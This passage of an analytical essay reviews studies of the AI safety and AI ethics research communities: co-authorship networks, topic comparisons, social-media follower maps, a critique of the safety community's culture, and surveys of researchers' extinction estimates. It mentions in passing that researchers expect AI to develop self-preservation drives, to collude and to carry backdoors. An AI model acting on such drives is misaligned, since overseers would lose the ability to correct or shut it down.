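Even random labels would produce some homophily, so Roytburg and Miller compared the real network with two kinds of randomised network (null models). For the first, they kept every link and shuffled the labels, which would leave about half of the links within a group if the two groups were similar in size. For the second, they kept each author's number of co-authors but chose those co-authors at random. They ran each version 1,000 times, and the real network was more divided than chance would explain in both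 comparisons (p < 0.01).

These tests don't address a problem with the headline figure. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1 percent as collaborations between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics, yet their own table classes 51 percent of the 4,564 authors as mixed. The three percentages fit together exactly if every link in the calculation joins people from just two groups, which leaves no place for a mixed group. For each link between safety and ethics, there would then be about 2.8 links inside safety and 2.1 inside ethics, so 4.9 out of every 5.9 links, or 83.1 percent, would be within a group.

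Dropping the mixed authors can't be the explanation, though. The paper defines a pure safety author as someone who has written only pure safety papers, and defines pure ethics authors the same way. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author could therefore never have written a paper together, so there would be no links between the groups. Roytburg and Miller must have assigned at least some mixed authors to one side or the other, but they don't explain how.

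The rule matters because an author's label comes from their papers, and co-authors share papers. If two researchers have two publications each, one of them joint, the joint paper is half of each person's record, so they will tend to land in the same group whatever their other views. Neither null model corrects for this, because both break the connection between a link and the paper that produced it. A fairer test would label each pair of co-authors using only the papers they did not write together. The real separation is probably smaller than 83.1 percent, but the published tables don't show by how much. Roytburg and Miller released their code and filtered data with the 2026 version of the paper, so someone could measure the difference.

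Roytburg and Miller also built a second network, in which a line joins two papers that share an author. The share of links inside a group falls to 71.2 percent overall and to 46.5 percent for safety papers in this network. Leaving mixed papers aside, a safety paper was slightly more likely to share an author with an ethics paper than with another safety paper. Prolific authors dominate this count, since someone with 20 papers creates 190 links. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with two communities that never meet. Roytburg and Miller think a small number of authors who work on both subjects connect the two literatures.

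Roytburg and Miller's abstract says that 5 percent of papers account for more than 85 percent of the connections between the fields, but the table behind this claim counts authors. The best-connected 5 percent of authors, roughly 230 people, lie on 88.1 percent of the shortest routes from a safety author to an ethics author. But a few prolific people lie on most of the short routes in almost any co-author network. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random, the top 5 percent still lay on 86.4 percent of the routes, so the divide between safety and ethics explains less than two percentage points of the 88.1 percent. They also argue that the connection is fragile, because the top 1 percent's share drops to zero once the 100 best-connected authors are removed, but the same happens in the randomised networks.

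Chains of up to five co-authorships connect 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs of researchers, compared with 21.5 percent when the field labels are assigned at random, so the two fields are less connected than chance would predict. But chains of that length connect only 15.0 percent of pairs within ethics, against 23.6 percent within safety. An ethics researcher is therefore less likely to be connected within five steps to another ethics researcher than to a safety researcher. At seven steps, the difference between pairs inside a field and pairs across fields is no longer statistically significant. This pattern looks more like a fairly dense safety cluster and a scattered ethics field than two closed camps.

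The map also omits much of the safety community, and the writers most worried about extinction may be the least likely to appear on it. The two specialist ethics conferences supplied 1,349 of the 6,442 papers, while the third specialist conference, on secure and trustworthy machine learning, supplied 112. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, point out that safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so excluding preprints and forum posts probably removes more safety work than ethics work.

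People choose co-authors differently from how they choose reading. They write papers with supervisors, office neighbours and colleagues on the same grant. An ethics researcher who reads the Alignment Forum every morning in order to argue with it gains no co-author link by doing so. Roytburg and Miller considered using citations, which are closer to reading, but decided against it because a citation is an imperfect sign of how the citing author received the work. That is a fair reason if the aim is to measure collaboration, but leaving out citations makes the result less useful for judging who is exposed to what.

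### What the groups write about

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted papers by source rather than by keyword. Their ethics set contains all 1,770 papers from the two specialist ethics conferences since 2018. Their safety set has 1,780 papers, taken from an earlier review and from the websites of 35 laboratories and of individual researchers known for safety work. They compared only titles and abstracts and left out blog posts.

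The vocabularies differ largely as expected. Racial disparity, injustice and facial recognition come up almost entirely in the ethics papers, and catastrophic risk and backdoor attacks (hidden triggers planted in a model) almost entirely in the safety papers. One of the two authors then assigned each of the 3,550 abstracts up to three kinds of risk. Algorithms that manage workers and people's lack of any way to challenge an automated decision got much attention only in the ethics papers, while AI systems that improve themselves or collude with one another got much attention only in the safety papers.

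Ethics and safety researchers both worried about models nobody can explain, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use, but they tended to want different things. An ethics paper about a bad benchmark is usually concerned with fair outcomes, while a safety paper is usually concerned with whether the test would detect a dangerous ability.

The gap between safety and ethics papers has narrowed over time. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used software that turns each title and abstract into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings. The average similarity between the two sets has risen, mainly because safety papers have moved towards the typical ethics paper. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that researchers who write with AI tools may be starting to sound alike, which could have contributed to the rise if both fields turned to the same chatbots after 2022. They also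 warn that the two fields' language could converge without either reading the other's work, since groups that work in parallel can rediscover each other's ideas without citing them.

Sampling papers from the most typical venues on each side left out many of the researchers who publish on both subjects at general conferences, so the two vocabularies probably look further apart than they are in the field as a whole.

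Forums are better than conferences for tracking how a group changes, because posts are dated and appear within days of an event. One team analysed 884 LessWrong posts tagged "ai-risk" or "alignment" from the year before and the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and published its results on the same site. It separated posts about abstract risk, meaning future threats such as a superintelligence that kills everyone in pursuit of some other goal, from posts about tangible risk, meaning the misuse of existing systems, for example by criminals who want help writing malware.

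To sort the posts, the team wrote 32 example sentences of each kind and used software to measure which set each post resembled more. Three people also classified 40 of the posts by hand. The software matched their agreed answer 85 percent of the time, while any two of the people agreed about 80 percent of the time. The categories are therefore blurry, but the software classified posts about as well as a person would.

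The share of posts about tangible risk rose from 28.5 to 39.5 percent after ChatGPT's release. A stricter analysis, which excluded posts that were hard for the software to classify, gave an effect size of 0.41 standard deviations. At that size, a random post from after the release would be more tangible than a random post from before it about 61 percent of the time. The team calls this effect medium to large, but by the usual convention, in which 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium, it is between small and medium. The release of GPT-4 in March 2023 produced a smaller shift of 0.29, which faded under the strictest settings.

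So the forum's subject matter responded to events within a year, which counts against the idea that its members only repeat old arguments to one another. Some of the shift is an artefact, because one of the team's example sentences for tangible risk mentions ChatGPT, which no post could have mentioned before it existed. The analysis also doesn't separate established members who changed their subject from newcomers who arrived with a different one.

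The team also concluded that the forum had not split into camps, because 94 percent of authors had written posts of both kinds. That is hard to believe, because the collection had about 900 posts by 454 authors. Almost every author would need to have written at least one post of each kind, but on most forums a few people write a great deal and many write once. When the team counted only clear-cut posts, the overlap fell to 2.3 percent.

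A change of topic also doesn't show that someone changed their mind. A person can move from writing about superintelligence to writing about malware and keep the same p(doom), or raise it. ChatGPT was also easy for LessWrong to accept, because it made powerful AI seem closer, which many members already expected. The forum's response to events that go against its expectations would be more revealing, but a count of topics can't show that.

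### Whom people follow and which papers they notice

People follow accounts to see their posts, so follower lists are a better guide to who reads whom than author lists are. Brooks and Dupuis (2025), in *AI discourse analyzed (we looked at essays, Twitter, Bluesky, Truth Social)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describe an attempt to map the discussion of AI on X. Matt Brooks began with about 50 accounts he considered firmly focused on high-quality AI discussion. He added the accounts they followed, then the accounts those followed, and so on, ranking each account by how many highly ranked accounts followed it. A language model read up to 1,000 posts from each account and scored how much of the content was about AI. He removed organisations, and also anyone with more than 300,000 followers, because he thought such people were too widely popular to be informative about a niche. About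 740 accounts and 400,000 posts remained.

The choice of the first 50 accounts affects every later round. Suppose there are two equally large camps, 83 percent of follows stay inside a camp (a figure borrowed from the co-author map for illustration), and 40 of the 50 starting accounts belong to the same camp. About 70 percent of the accounts they follow will be from that camp, then 63 percent in the next round and 59 percent in the one after. The tilt fades slowly, so a ranking built from the first few rounds would still make one camp look more central than it is. Nobody can check this without knowing how the 50 divide, and the camps disagree about which accounts are "high quality". The follower limit also distorts the map, because it removes the accounts that most people in the field are likely to have in common.

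A language model summarised each account's views, and Brooks sorted the summaries into five groups:

- a "pragmatic safety establishment", which thinks institutions and testing can make advanced AI safe
- "high p(doom)ers", who want a moratorium
- "frontier capability maximizers", who want to scale up and fix problems along the way
- "open source democratizers", who fear that a few companies will control AI
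- "paradigm skeptics", who doubt that today's methods lead to general intelligence and want more attention on present harms

Four of the five groups are named after positions in the debate over how to build or stop very powerful AI. The last combines people who would not normally be grouped together, since a roboticist who thinks language models are a dead end may not share the AI ethics community's concern with discrimination. Someone who started from 50 ethics researchers might well have divided them into several groups and put everyone worried about extinction in one.

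The map also leaves out what would be its most interesting result, whether worried people mostly follow other worried people. Brooks had the data to check this roughly, since he had the follow lists and a language model's rough estimate of many accounts' p(doom). The post instead gives a ranking and the five groups. The groups are based on what people write, so they don't show how much each group sees of the others.

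Brooks and Dupuis offer one clue to shared reading, a list of the AI-related websites that people linked to most often. The top 30 includes Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, the Alignment Forum and several blogs popular on LessWrong, but not Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter. The links came from X, Substack, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Because the last two are main forums for the AI safety community, the list reflects that community's habits better than the field's.

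Their post also covers the general public, using data from Bluesky, which leans left, and Truth Social, which leans right. Dupuis had OpenAI's GPT-5 extract claims about AI from 10,000 posts on each. Bluesky users mostly dismissed AI as hype and ridiculed fears about its safety, whereas some Truth Social users cited Yudkowsky in good faith. According to the post, 64 percent of claims on Bluesky were very negative, but a reader pointed out that the accompanying chart gave that figure for "somewhat negative" and only 15 percent for "very negative". Dupuis accepted the correction, called the work "fairly low-effort and exploratory", and stood by the finding that praise for AI was almost absent from Bluesky. If that is right, a researcher who moves from X to Bluesky to escape the ranking algorithm will also meet a different audience.

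Researchers who want papers rather than opinions often rely on a few accounts that post new ones. Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, studied the accounts of a user known as AK and of Aran Komatsuzaki, the only two that met their criteria of regularly posting fresh preprints to a large audience without mainly promoting themselves. AK had shared 9,171 different papers between late 2018 and October 2023, about five a day, and Komatsuzaki 1,273. About 65 percent of Komatsuzaki's choices had also appeared on AK's account, so someone who already followed AK would have gained only around 450 new papers by also following Komatsuzaki.

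Weissburg and colleagues matched each paper shared by AK or Komatsuzaki with one that neither had shared. The matched papers came from the same venue and year, covered a similar topic and had authors with similar citation records. Papers shared by AK had a median of 24 citations, compared with 14 for their matches. For Komatsuzaki, the medians were 31 and 12.

Part of this gap could arise because the two accounts pick better papers, which would have been cited more anyway. To check this, Weissburg and colleagues compared the scores that conference reviewers had given, which were available for 939 of 7,222 pairs, and found no significant difference between the shared papers and their partners. Before any correction for unmeasured differences, shared papers were 19 percentage points more likely to be in the top half for citations and 9 points more likely to be in the top tenth. When the researchers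 subtracted the corresponding difference in review scores, as a stand-in for those unmeasured differences, the effect shrank but stayed above zero.

That subtraction works only if the hidden advantages of a shared paper raise its review scores and its citations equally, and many plausible ones don't. A striking demonstration or a well-known company's publicity could bring a paper to AK's attention and also earn it citations while doing little for its scores, particularly as reviewers at many conferences don't see who the authors are. The pairs matched authors' citation records but not their employers. The accounts can't have been picking papers that already had many citations, though, because half of the papers appeared on X within a day of their release.

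Randomised trials would settle the matter. Weissburg and colleagues acknowledge that trials in other fields found no significant gain in citations from tweets, but argue that machine-learning researchers use X much more and that these two accounts have far larger audiences than those in earlier studies. Both are reasonable explanations of why the result might differ in AI, but neither shows that it does. The two accounts probably affect which papers AI researchers notice, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

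Weissburg and colleagues didn't sort the papers by whether they dealt with safety, ethics or neither, so none of this concerns AI risk directly. But if thousands of researchers are choosing from the same short list, as they may be, they would see or miss the same papers on deceptive AI, and could mistake two people's selection for the state of the field. Weissburg and colleagues raise a similar worry about geography. Between 2018 and 2021, both accounts shared mainly papers from American institutions while China's share of AI preprints was rising, though the location of many authors was unknown.

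### How one community teaches its members

Counts of links don't show how people come to hold their views. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jazwinska and colleagues (2024) study this in the AI safety community by examining four places where its ideas develop and spread: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that several overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", which they define as having clear shared values and methods of producing knowledge. In their view, the community's recruiting and research reinforce each other.

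Ahmed and colleagues open with an imaginary computer science student who is interested in the ethics of technology and wants to meet like-minded people. The student joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, discovers the forums and chooses a career reducing risks from AI. While working at a company that builds language models, the student keeps reading papers posted to the same forums, and eventually realises how many personal and professional decisions the community has shaped. In this story the student is curious before doing the reading and becomes worried after it, a sequence that a network map can't show. Ahmed and colleagues say the path approximates a very real one, but the example doesn't show how many people took it, or how many read the same book and were unconvinced.

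Ahmed and colleagues also stress the role of funding. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, paid for many organisations and projects that spread these ideas. The fund dissolved when his exchange went bankrupt, but they found the community still strong afterwards. That suggests the community doesn't depend on any single donor, though funding may still influence what its members study.

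The hosts of a podcast episode, *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, give a blunter version of her view, in which the community is propped up by urgency that it keeps reproducing. This is plausible, since forecasts of imminent danger attract recruits and funding, and some of the recruits go on to write forecasts. But a community that was right about an urgent danger would also publish forecasts, recruit students and offer prizes, so the pattern is little evidence either way about whether the danger is real. It is more useful for judging how independent the forecasts are, because forecasters who came up through the same reading groups are not fully separate sources.

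Ahmed and colleagues studied this community in depth but not its rivals, so they can't say whether it is more closed than others. University machine learning also passes on its assumptions through supervisors, conferences and hiring. The Ahmed paper appeared in a special issue by critics of the field, "Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power". The issue's editors, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, argue that a small group of wealthy industrialists appears to limit what computer scientists can say in mainstream publications.

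The paper reached the community it describes. Someone posted its abstract and introduction on LessWrong, where the post drew three comments. One reader found the text hard to get through and couldn't identify the main point, the poster explained that it was someone else's work, and the third comment was about formatting. None addressed the paper's argument. Three comments are too few to show how the forum treats its critics, but they suggest that a criticism can reach people inside a bubble and still have no effect.

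Other evidence suggests that the community agrees less than the phrase "epistemic community" implies. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts conducted between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked what they expected to happen, which research would reduce existential risk the most and what mistakes their community had made, and asked them to give their own views without deferring to other people's. Their answers were more divided than an outsider might expect. However, all of them already took existential risk seriously, so the interviews show a range of views about what to do, not about whether the central worry is justified.

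In *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott also found disagreement when they compared effective altruists' work on AI safety, tropical diseases and lab-grown meat. In all three areas, claims to scientific expertise were central to how members justified their choices, but ambitions to direct research and redefine who counts as an expert were contested.

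*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, argues that researchers worried about existential risk built a separate intellectual world, and so escaped academia's burdens but perhaps lost some of its strengths. One reader's comment on Transformer blames money rather than culture. The reader argues that anyone who can't pay for their own research has to fit it to the preferences of a company, a university or a funder, and that even a small organisation often has a larger sponsor behind it. On this view, a researcher who leaves the safety community for a university would still face such pressures, though from different sources.

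Checking by outsiders is supposed to be one of academia's strengths. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026), which proposes a code of research norms for the field, includes a small test of whether it happens. None of the ten alignment papers in the sample cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. With so few papers, the true rate of papers citing such checks could be as high as 28 percent, and only one person did the coding. Navaie didn't code a comparison set of ordinary machine-learning papers, where independent replication may be just as rare.

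## Surveys of what AI researchers read, know and fear

With surveys, teams can ask researchers directly what they read and how dangerous they think AI is, which they can't do with author lists or follower lists. But the teams behind the largest surveys of AI researchers have published a lot about what researchers fear and almost nothing about what they read. The best evidence on how the two are related comes from a pre-ChatGPT study of social harms and a much smaller survey of who knows AI safety terms.

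### News attention and expected harm

Luye Bao, then a doctoral student in mass communications, collected the most direct evidence. For the dissertation *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Bao emailed 29,655 scientists at American institutions who had published on AI between 2010 and 2020. About 8 percent answered, in March and April 2022. Bao excluded those in the arts and humanities and those who said their work was unrelated to AI, which left 2,199 people in the analysis.

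Bao compared people who answered the first email with people who needed reminders, found few differences, and concluded that the sample had no overt self-selection. But everyone in that comparison eventually answered, so it provides little evidence about the 92 percent who didn't.

Respondents rated how likely various possible consequences of AI were, on a seven-point scale from "not at all likely" to "certain". The analysis covered four benefits (a stronger American economy, better national security, better health and help in fighting terrorism) and four harms (worse inequality, too much power for some people, threats to personal liberties and lost jobs). The questionnaire did not include extinction or loss of control, so "risk" in Bao's results means social harm. The survey closed about seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

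Bao used latent class analysis, which groups people by similar patterns of answers, to sort the scientists into five groups. The largest, which Bao called ambivalent (41 percent), thought both the benefits and the harms likely. A supportive group (23 percent) expected the benefits but not most of the harms. A sceptical group (21 percent) expected the harms and doubted the benefits. They are sceptical of AI, which makes them nearly the opposite of the AI risk sceptics whom Yampolskiy criticises. Of the two smallest groups, one (9 percent) gave middling answers to most questions and the other (6 percent) thought most of the consequences unlikely.

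The sizes of these groups are uncertain. Bao published a new version of the analysis in 2025 with Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard, in the *Journal of Risk Research*. According to *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), the sceptical group shrank to 9.5 percent in the new version and the middling one grew to 28.8. The scientists were almost certainly the same people, since the article's total of 2,352 matches the number who completed the 2022 questionnaire, but they were sorted differently. In the dissertation, Bao first collapsed the seven possible answers into three levels. The article uses a related method, latent profile analysis, which normally works on the scores themselves. The ambivalent group was 41 percent both times, so its size is more reliable. The table gives both sets of shares, with the 2022 averages for attention to news on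 a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (a lot).

| Group | Share in the 2022 dissertation | Share in the 2025 article | Attention to political news | Attention to science news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | 41% | 40.9% | 3.65 | 3.64 |
| Supportive | 23% | 20.6% | 3.38 | 3.55 |
| Sceptical | 21% | 9.5% | 3.72 | 3.64 |
| Ambiguous | 9% | 28.8% | 3.55 | 3.53 |
| Indifferent | 6% | 0.2% | 3.38 | 3.44 |

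Scientists who expected more harm followed political news more closely, but the gap between the sceptical and supportive groups was only a third of a point. Bao used a regression to test whether expected harm was still linked to following political news after holding constant other factors, including age, sex, political ideology, trust in scientists' judgement, research field and how widely people collaborated.

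Scientists who paid more attention to political news tended to expect more harm (standardised coefficient 0.16). Someone who paid a lot of attention to it would score about three quarters of a point higher on the seven-point harm scale than someone who paid none. Attention to science news was weakly associated with expecting both more harm (0.07) and more benefit (0.06). Bao had predicted that scientists who paid more attention to science news would expect less harm.

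Together, the factors Bao measured explained only 10.2 percent of the variation in expected harm. News attention added 3.5 percentage points, and values such as ideology and trust in scientists added 4.6. Bao entered values first, so if liberal scientists both expect more harm and follow politics more closely, the regression attributes that overlap to values. News attention might have added more if it had been entered first. For expected benefits, values added 8.6 points and news attention added 0.3.

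Bao interprets the pattern as a media effect, in which coverage teaches scientists about people whose lives differ from theirs. That may be right, but scientists who already care about political subjects such as inequality, concentrated power and civil liberties have a reason both to follow political news and to expect AI to do harm in these areas. A one-time survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

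Bao also asked how often, over the previous three years, people had read articles, policy documents or reports about the societal implications of AI or about its ethics. The average was 3.2 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (very often). The correlation between reading frequency and expected harm was 0.09, which accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation. Careless answering is unlikely to explain this weak correlation, because answers to the two reading questions agreed closely (a correlation of 0.74). Worry about AI thus seems more closely linked to following political news than to reading about AI's social effects, but the comparison is rough because the 0.16 for political news allows for other factors and the 0.09 doesn't.

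Reading could still matter despite the weak link, because the question measured only how much people read, not which views they read. Someone who reads every week that fears about facial recognition are exaggerated scores the same as someone who reads every week that they are justified, and if the two end up at opposite extremes, their answers cancel out. Similarly, the data don't distinguish a scientist who follows politics on Fox News from one who follows it in the *New York Times*.

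Reading was more closely related to opinions about who should govern AI. When asked which of thirteen bodies should have a say in new regulations, 30 percent of the scientists wanted nearly all of them involved, from citizens to the White House, while 17 percent were lukewarm about almost everyone except university scientists. Each extra point on the reading scale was associated with about 22 percent lower odds of being in the lukewarm group rather than the inclusive one. Scientists who read more were also less likely to think existing regulation of AI applications was sufficient. Here too, the interest may have come before the reading.

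### Knowing the terms of AI safety

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and got 111 responses. Respondents rated how well they knew four concepts from machine learning and four from AI safety, a measure that should reflect what they had read. They also rated their agreement with nine statements about advanced AI, which Field drew from objections researchers had raised in 42 earlier interviews.

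The answers tended to cluster into two worldviews, which Field calls "tool" and "agent". People who expected future AI systems to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that misbehaving systems could simply be switched off and that catastrophic risks were overstated. Others expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. These worldviews describe correlations between beliefs, and individuals don't always fit them. For example, about 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 percent thought such risks generally overstated, so at least one in five agreed with both.

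Field's most quoted result concerns instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal would give an AI system reason to pursue certain others, such as keeping itself running. The body of the paper reports that 63 percent of the experts had never heard of the idea or had only heard of it, and that 21 percent knew it well or fairly well. The abstract wrongly states that only 21 percent had heard of it. At least 37 percent knew something about it, and some of the remaining 63 percent knew the name.

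Experts also lacked vocabulary from their own field. Field found that 43 percent had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation and 41 percent of Markov random fields, terms he took from university machine-learning courses. Experts knew safety terms less well than machine-learning terms, but part of that gap is specialists' ordinary ignorance of work outside their specialism. Experts can also hold an idea without knowing the term for it. About half (51 percent) agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, but fewer knew much about that term.

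People more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated, with a correlation of about −0.23. Field concludes that the link between unfamiliarity and low concern is strong, but a correlation of that size accounts for about 5 percent of the variation, and with 111 people the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.05 to −0.40. Some of the supporting comparisons rest on a handful of answers. Among people who knew "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 percent (about four people) agreed that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41 percent of the others.

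A few safety researchers may account for most of the correlation. Field's breakdown by occupation is consistent with 86 respondents, of whom eight worked on AI safety, and he recruited most of those eight through a Cambridge fellowship that also funded the survey. Their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57 out of 5, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. If their familiarity with instrumental convergence was two standard deviations above everyone else's, which is plausible for people who use the term at work, that gap would produce a correlation of about −0.24 even if familiarity and concern were unrelated among the other respondents. The paper gives no separate correlation for academics and engineers, the people Field's argument is about.

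One argument is that scepticism about AI safety may come more from not knowing the literature than from rejecting its premises. Yampolskiy has said much the same. But the scepticism may have come first and led researchers not to read the literature. Either order would produce the correlation Field found between the two.

A larger survey gives some reason to doubt that the connection is strong in either direction. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016. In the 2023 round, it asked how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. *FAQ* (Grace, 2025), a defence of the survey's methods by its leader, Katja Grace, reports results for those who answered "a little" or "very little", who had at most talked about the subject a few times. Their median probability of human extinction, or a similarly permanent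 loss of control over the future, was 5 percent, the same as for the whole sample.

This group should have given a lower figure if ignorance made people sceptical, or if worry made people read. The result counts a little against both explanations but doesn't rule out either, because people tend to answer in round numbers, and a median of 5 percent in two groups can hide real differences between them. Thinking about a subject is also not the same as reading about it.

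Field's other results fit his explanation poorly. Participants read a short passage partway through the survey, and their opinions hardly changed. Only 27 percent agreed that existing machine-learning methods can produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists. Safety researchers were much more likely to agree than academics. Someone who thinks today's methods won't lead to AGI could know every term on Field's list and still see no urgency, because they disagree with a premise of the argument for urgency. One respondent said the main misconception about catastrophic risk is that the current approach leads to general AI at all.

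To find out whether researchers' reading or their worries change first, someone would have to survey the same people about both at least twice, some months apart.

### Three percent and five percent

The two largest surveys seem to contradict each other, and people on each side of the debate can quote the one they prefer.

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024. In June and July 2024 they asked, among other things, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They received 3,718 written answers and sorted them by hand into 51 categories, after trying software and finding the result unhelpful. The most common worry was malicious use (10.6 percent), followed by misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and the effect on jobs (7.1). Existential risk accounted for 3.4 percent.

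*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Half of them put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at 5 percent or more. In the later journal version, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart add that between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded.

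Both results can be true because the two teams asked different questions. A researcher who sees a 5 percent chance that AI eventually destroys humanity may still worry most about false videos, because they are nearly certain that AI is already filling the internet with them. The AI Impacts respondents' answers fit this pattern, since more than half thought that misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality deserved substantial or extreme concern. If the two samples held the same views, only about one in fifteen of those who gave extinction a 5 percent or greater chance would have named it as their greatest worry.

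This is still odd, because most people would consider a 5 percent chance of everyone dying worse than a great deal of misinformation, and one might expect anyone who meant the number literally to be preoccupied by it. Perhaps people worry about what is near and visible, or don't hold the number very firmly. Grace lists the objection that people unused to probabilities may write 5 percent when they mean something far smaller. Asking the same people both questions would help.

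The 3 percent figure also depends on how the UCL team drew its categories. Besides "existential risk", the team had separate categories for "alignment and control" (4.0 percent), "advanced AI" (2.0), unspecified fears about safety (1.6) and "disempowerment" (1.0). It could put a single answer in up to three categories, so the share of people who named at least one of these five lies somewhere between 4 and 12 percent. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, concedes in the article *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3 percent figure "doesn't tell the full story" and mentions the larger group worried about control. The team's total for the harmful-use categories was nearly 25 percent. Even the highest possible total for loss of control is less than half of that, so the team's broader conclusion holds. The malicious-use category may also include some fears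 of catastrophe, since a person afraid that terrorists will build a pandemic virus with AI is describing deliberate misuse.

People who feared existential risk differed from the rest partly in their view of where the technology is heading. Fifty-one percent of the UCL respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable. Of these, 5 percent named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1 percent of those who disagreed, and 2 percent named hype, compared with 10 percent. This resembles Field's division between tools and agents, although the UCL team left AGI undefined and respondents may have had different things in mind. O'Donovan and colleagues compared people's worries with their gender, employer, optimism, view of the public and belief in AGI, but not with what they read.

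### The dispute over framing and response

O'Donovan and colleagues object to the AI Impacts survey in principle. They think it treats researchers as forecasters with privileged knowledge, and that demanding a probability of extinction hides how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are. In the *Scientific American* article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, says he declined to take part after reading the questions, because many came from what he calls "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some questions required respondents to assume that machines able to outperform people at every task will eventually be built. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, told the magazine that he regretted taking part, and complained that the questions gave no mechanism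 by which extinction would happen.

Grace replies that her team tested the framing. Half of the respondents answered questions about everyday harms such as misinformation before seeing any mention of extinction. The team also randomly assigned people to different versions of the extinction question, and the median answer to every version was 5 or 10 percent. This is good evidence that no single phrase produced the result, but it doesn't meet the objection of O'Donovan and colleagues, because every version requires a number. Their own question has the opposite defect. It allows only one answer, so it misses researchers whose second greatest fear is extinction.

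The argument is also about who responds. Grace compares the 15 percent response rate of her AI Impacts survey with 4 percent for the UCL survey. The UCL team, O'Donovan and colleagues, reports 7.6 percent and describes this as in line with Bao's 8 percent. But they counted everyone who started the survey, while Bao counted only people who had completed at least 80 percent of it. The 4,260 people in the UCL analysis are about 4.3 percent of those invited. Grace also points out that the UCL team excluded a fifth of the completed surveys. The UCL team says it kept only people who had ticked the consent form. AI Impacts paid its respondents about $50 each, and the UCL team paid nothing.

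A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who answer think differently from those who don't. In the AI Impacts survey, worried researchers may have been more likely to answer. Grace's team tried to prevent this with an invitation that mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people quit when extinction came up. Only 10.3 percent described the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines as a particular interest, which puts a rough upper limit on the share of safety specialists. The unchanged median among people who had barely thought about the subject is further evidence against this bias, because such people are unlikely to have answered out of alarm. It is more convincing here than as evidence about Field's theory.

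Sceptics who decline to answer are harder to account for. Dietterich is one, and Grace mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that around 10 percent of non-respondents may be avoiding the survey because of their opinions. She expects the effect to be small. In her figures, the median and the 45th percentile answers were both 5 percent, so at least 55 percent of respondents gave extinction a probability of 5 percent or more. If a tenth of non-respondents would have answered close to zero and the rest resemble respondents, that share falls to about 50 percent and the median barely stays at 5. If a fifth were such sceptics, the share would be about 46 percent, which is still a large minority, and the median would slip below 5.

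Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, told *Scientific American* that AI Impacts had left out the conferences devoted to AI ethics. She is right that the survey under-represents the AI ethics community, but this probably has little effect on the median, since the two main ethics conferences supplied only about 1 percent of the conference papers that Roytburg and Miller gathered. Mitchell also ignored her invitation to take the survey, as she does most unsolicited email, and suspects that junior people, who get less email, are more likely to reply. If so, the UCL survey has the same problem.

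Critics also object that AI Impacts has received funds from organisations linked to effective altruism. Grace answers that such funding is easy to find and that her team spent much of it on paying respondents to reduce bias. The UCL team, O'Donovan and colleagues, has commitments too. They use Narayanan and Kapoor's idea of AI as a "normal" technology to describe their results, and cite Ahmed and colleagues' critical account of the AI safety community. Neither team's background makes its survey answers false, but each chose a question that suits its own idea of what matters.

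Headlines narrow the picture further. According to *Scientific American*, the press reported in January 2024 that researchers think there is a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity, but that figure was the middle of a very wide range, not a shared estimate. Karanam's title asks whether AI researchers are concerned about the existential threat and adds, "Our survey suggests not", which is a stronger claim than that few of them rank it first. A reader who sees only one of these claims will misjudge what AI researchers believe, even though a survey of thousands of people appears to support it.

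### Newer surveys

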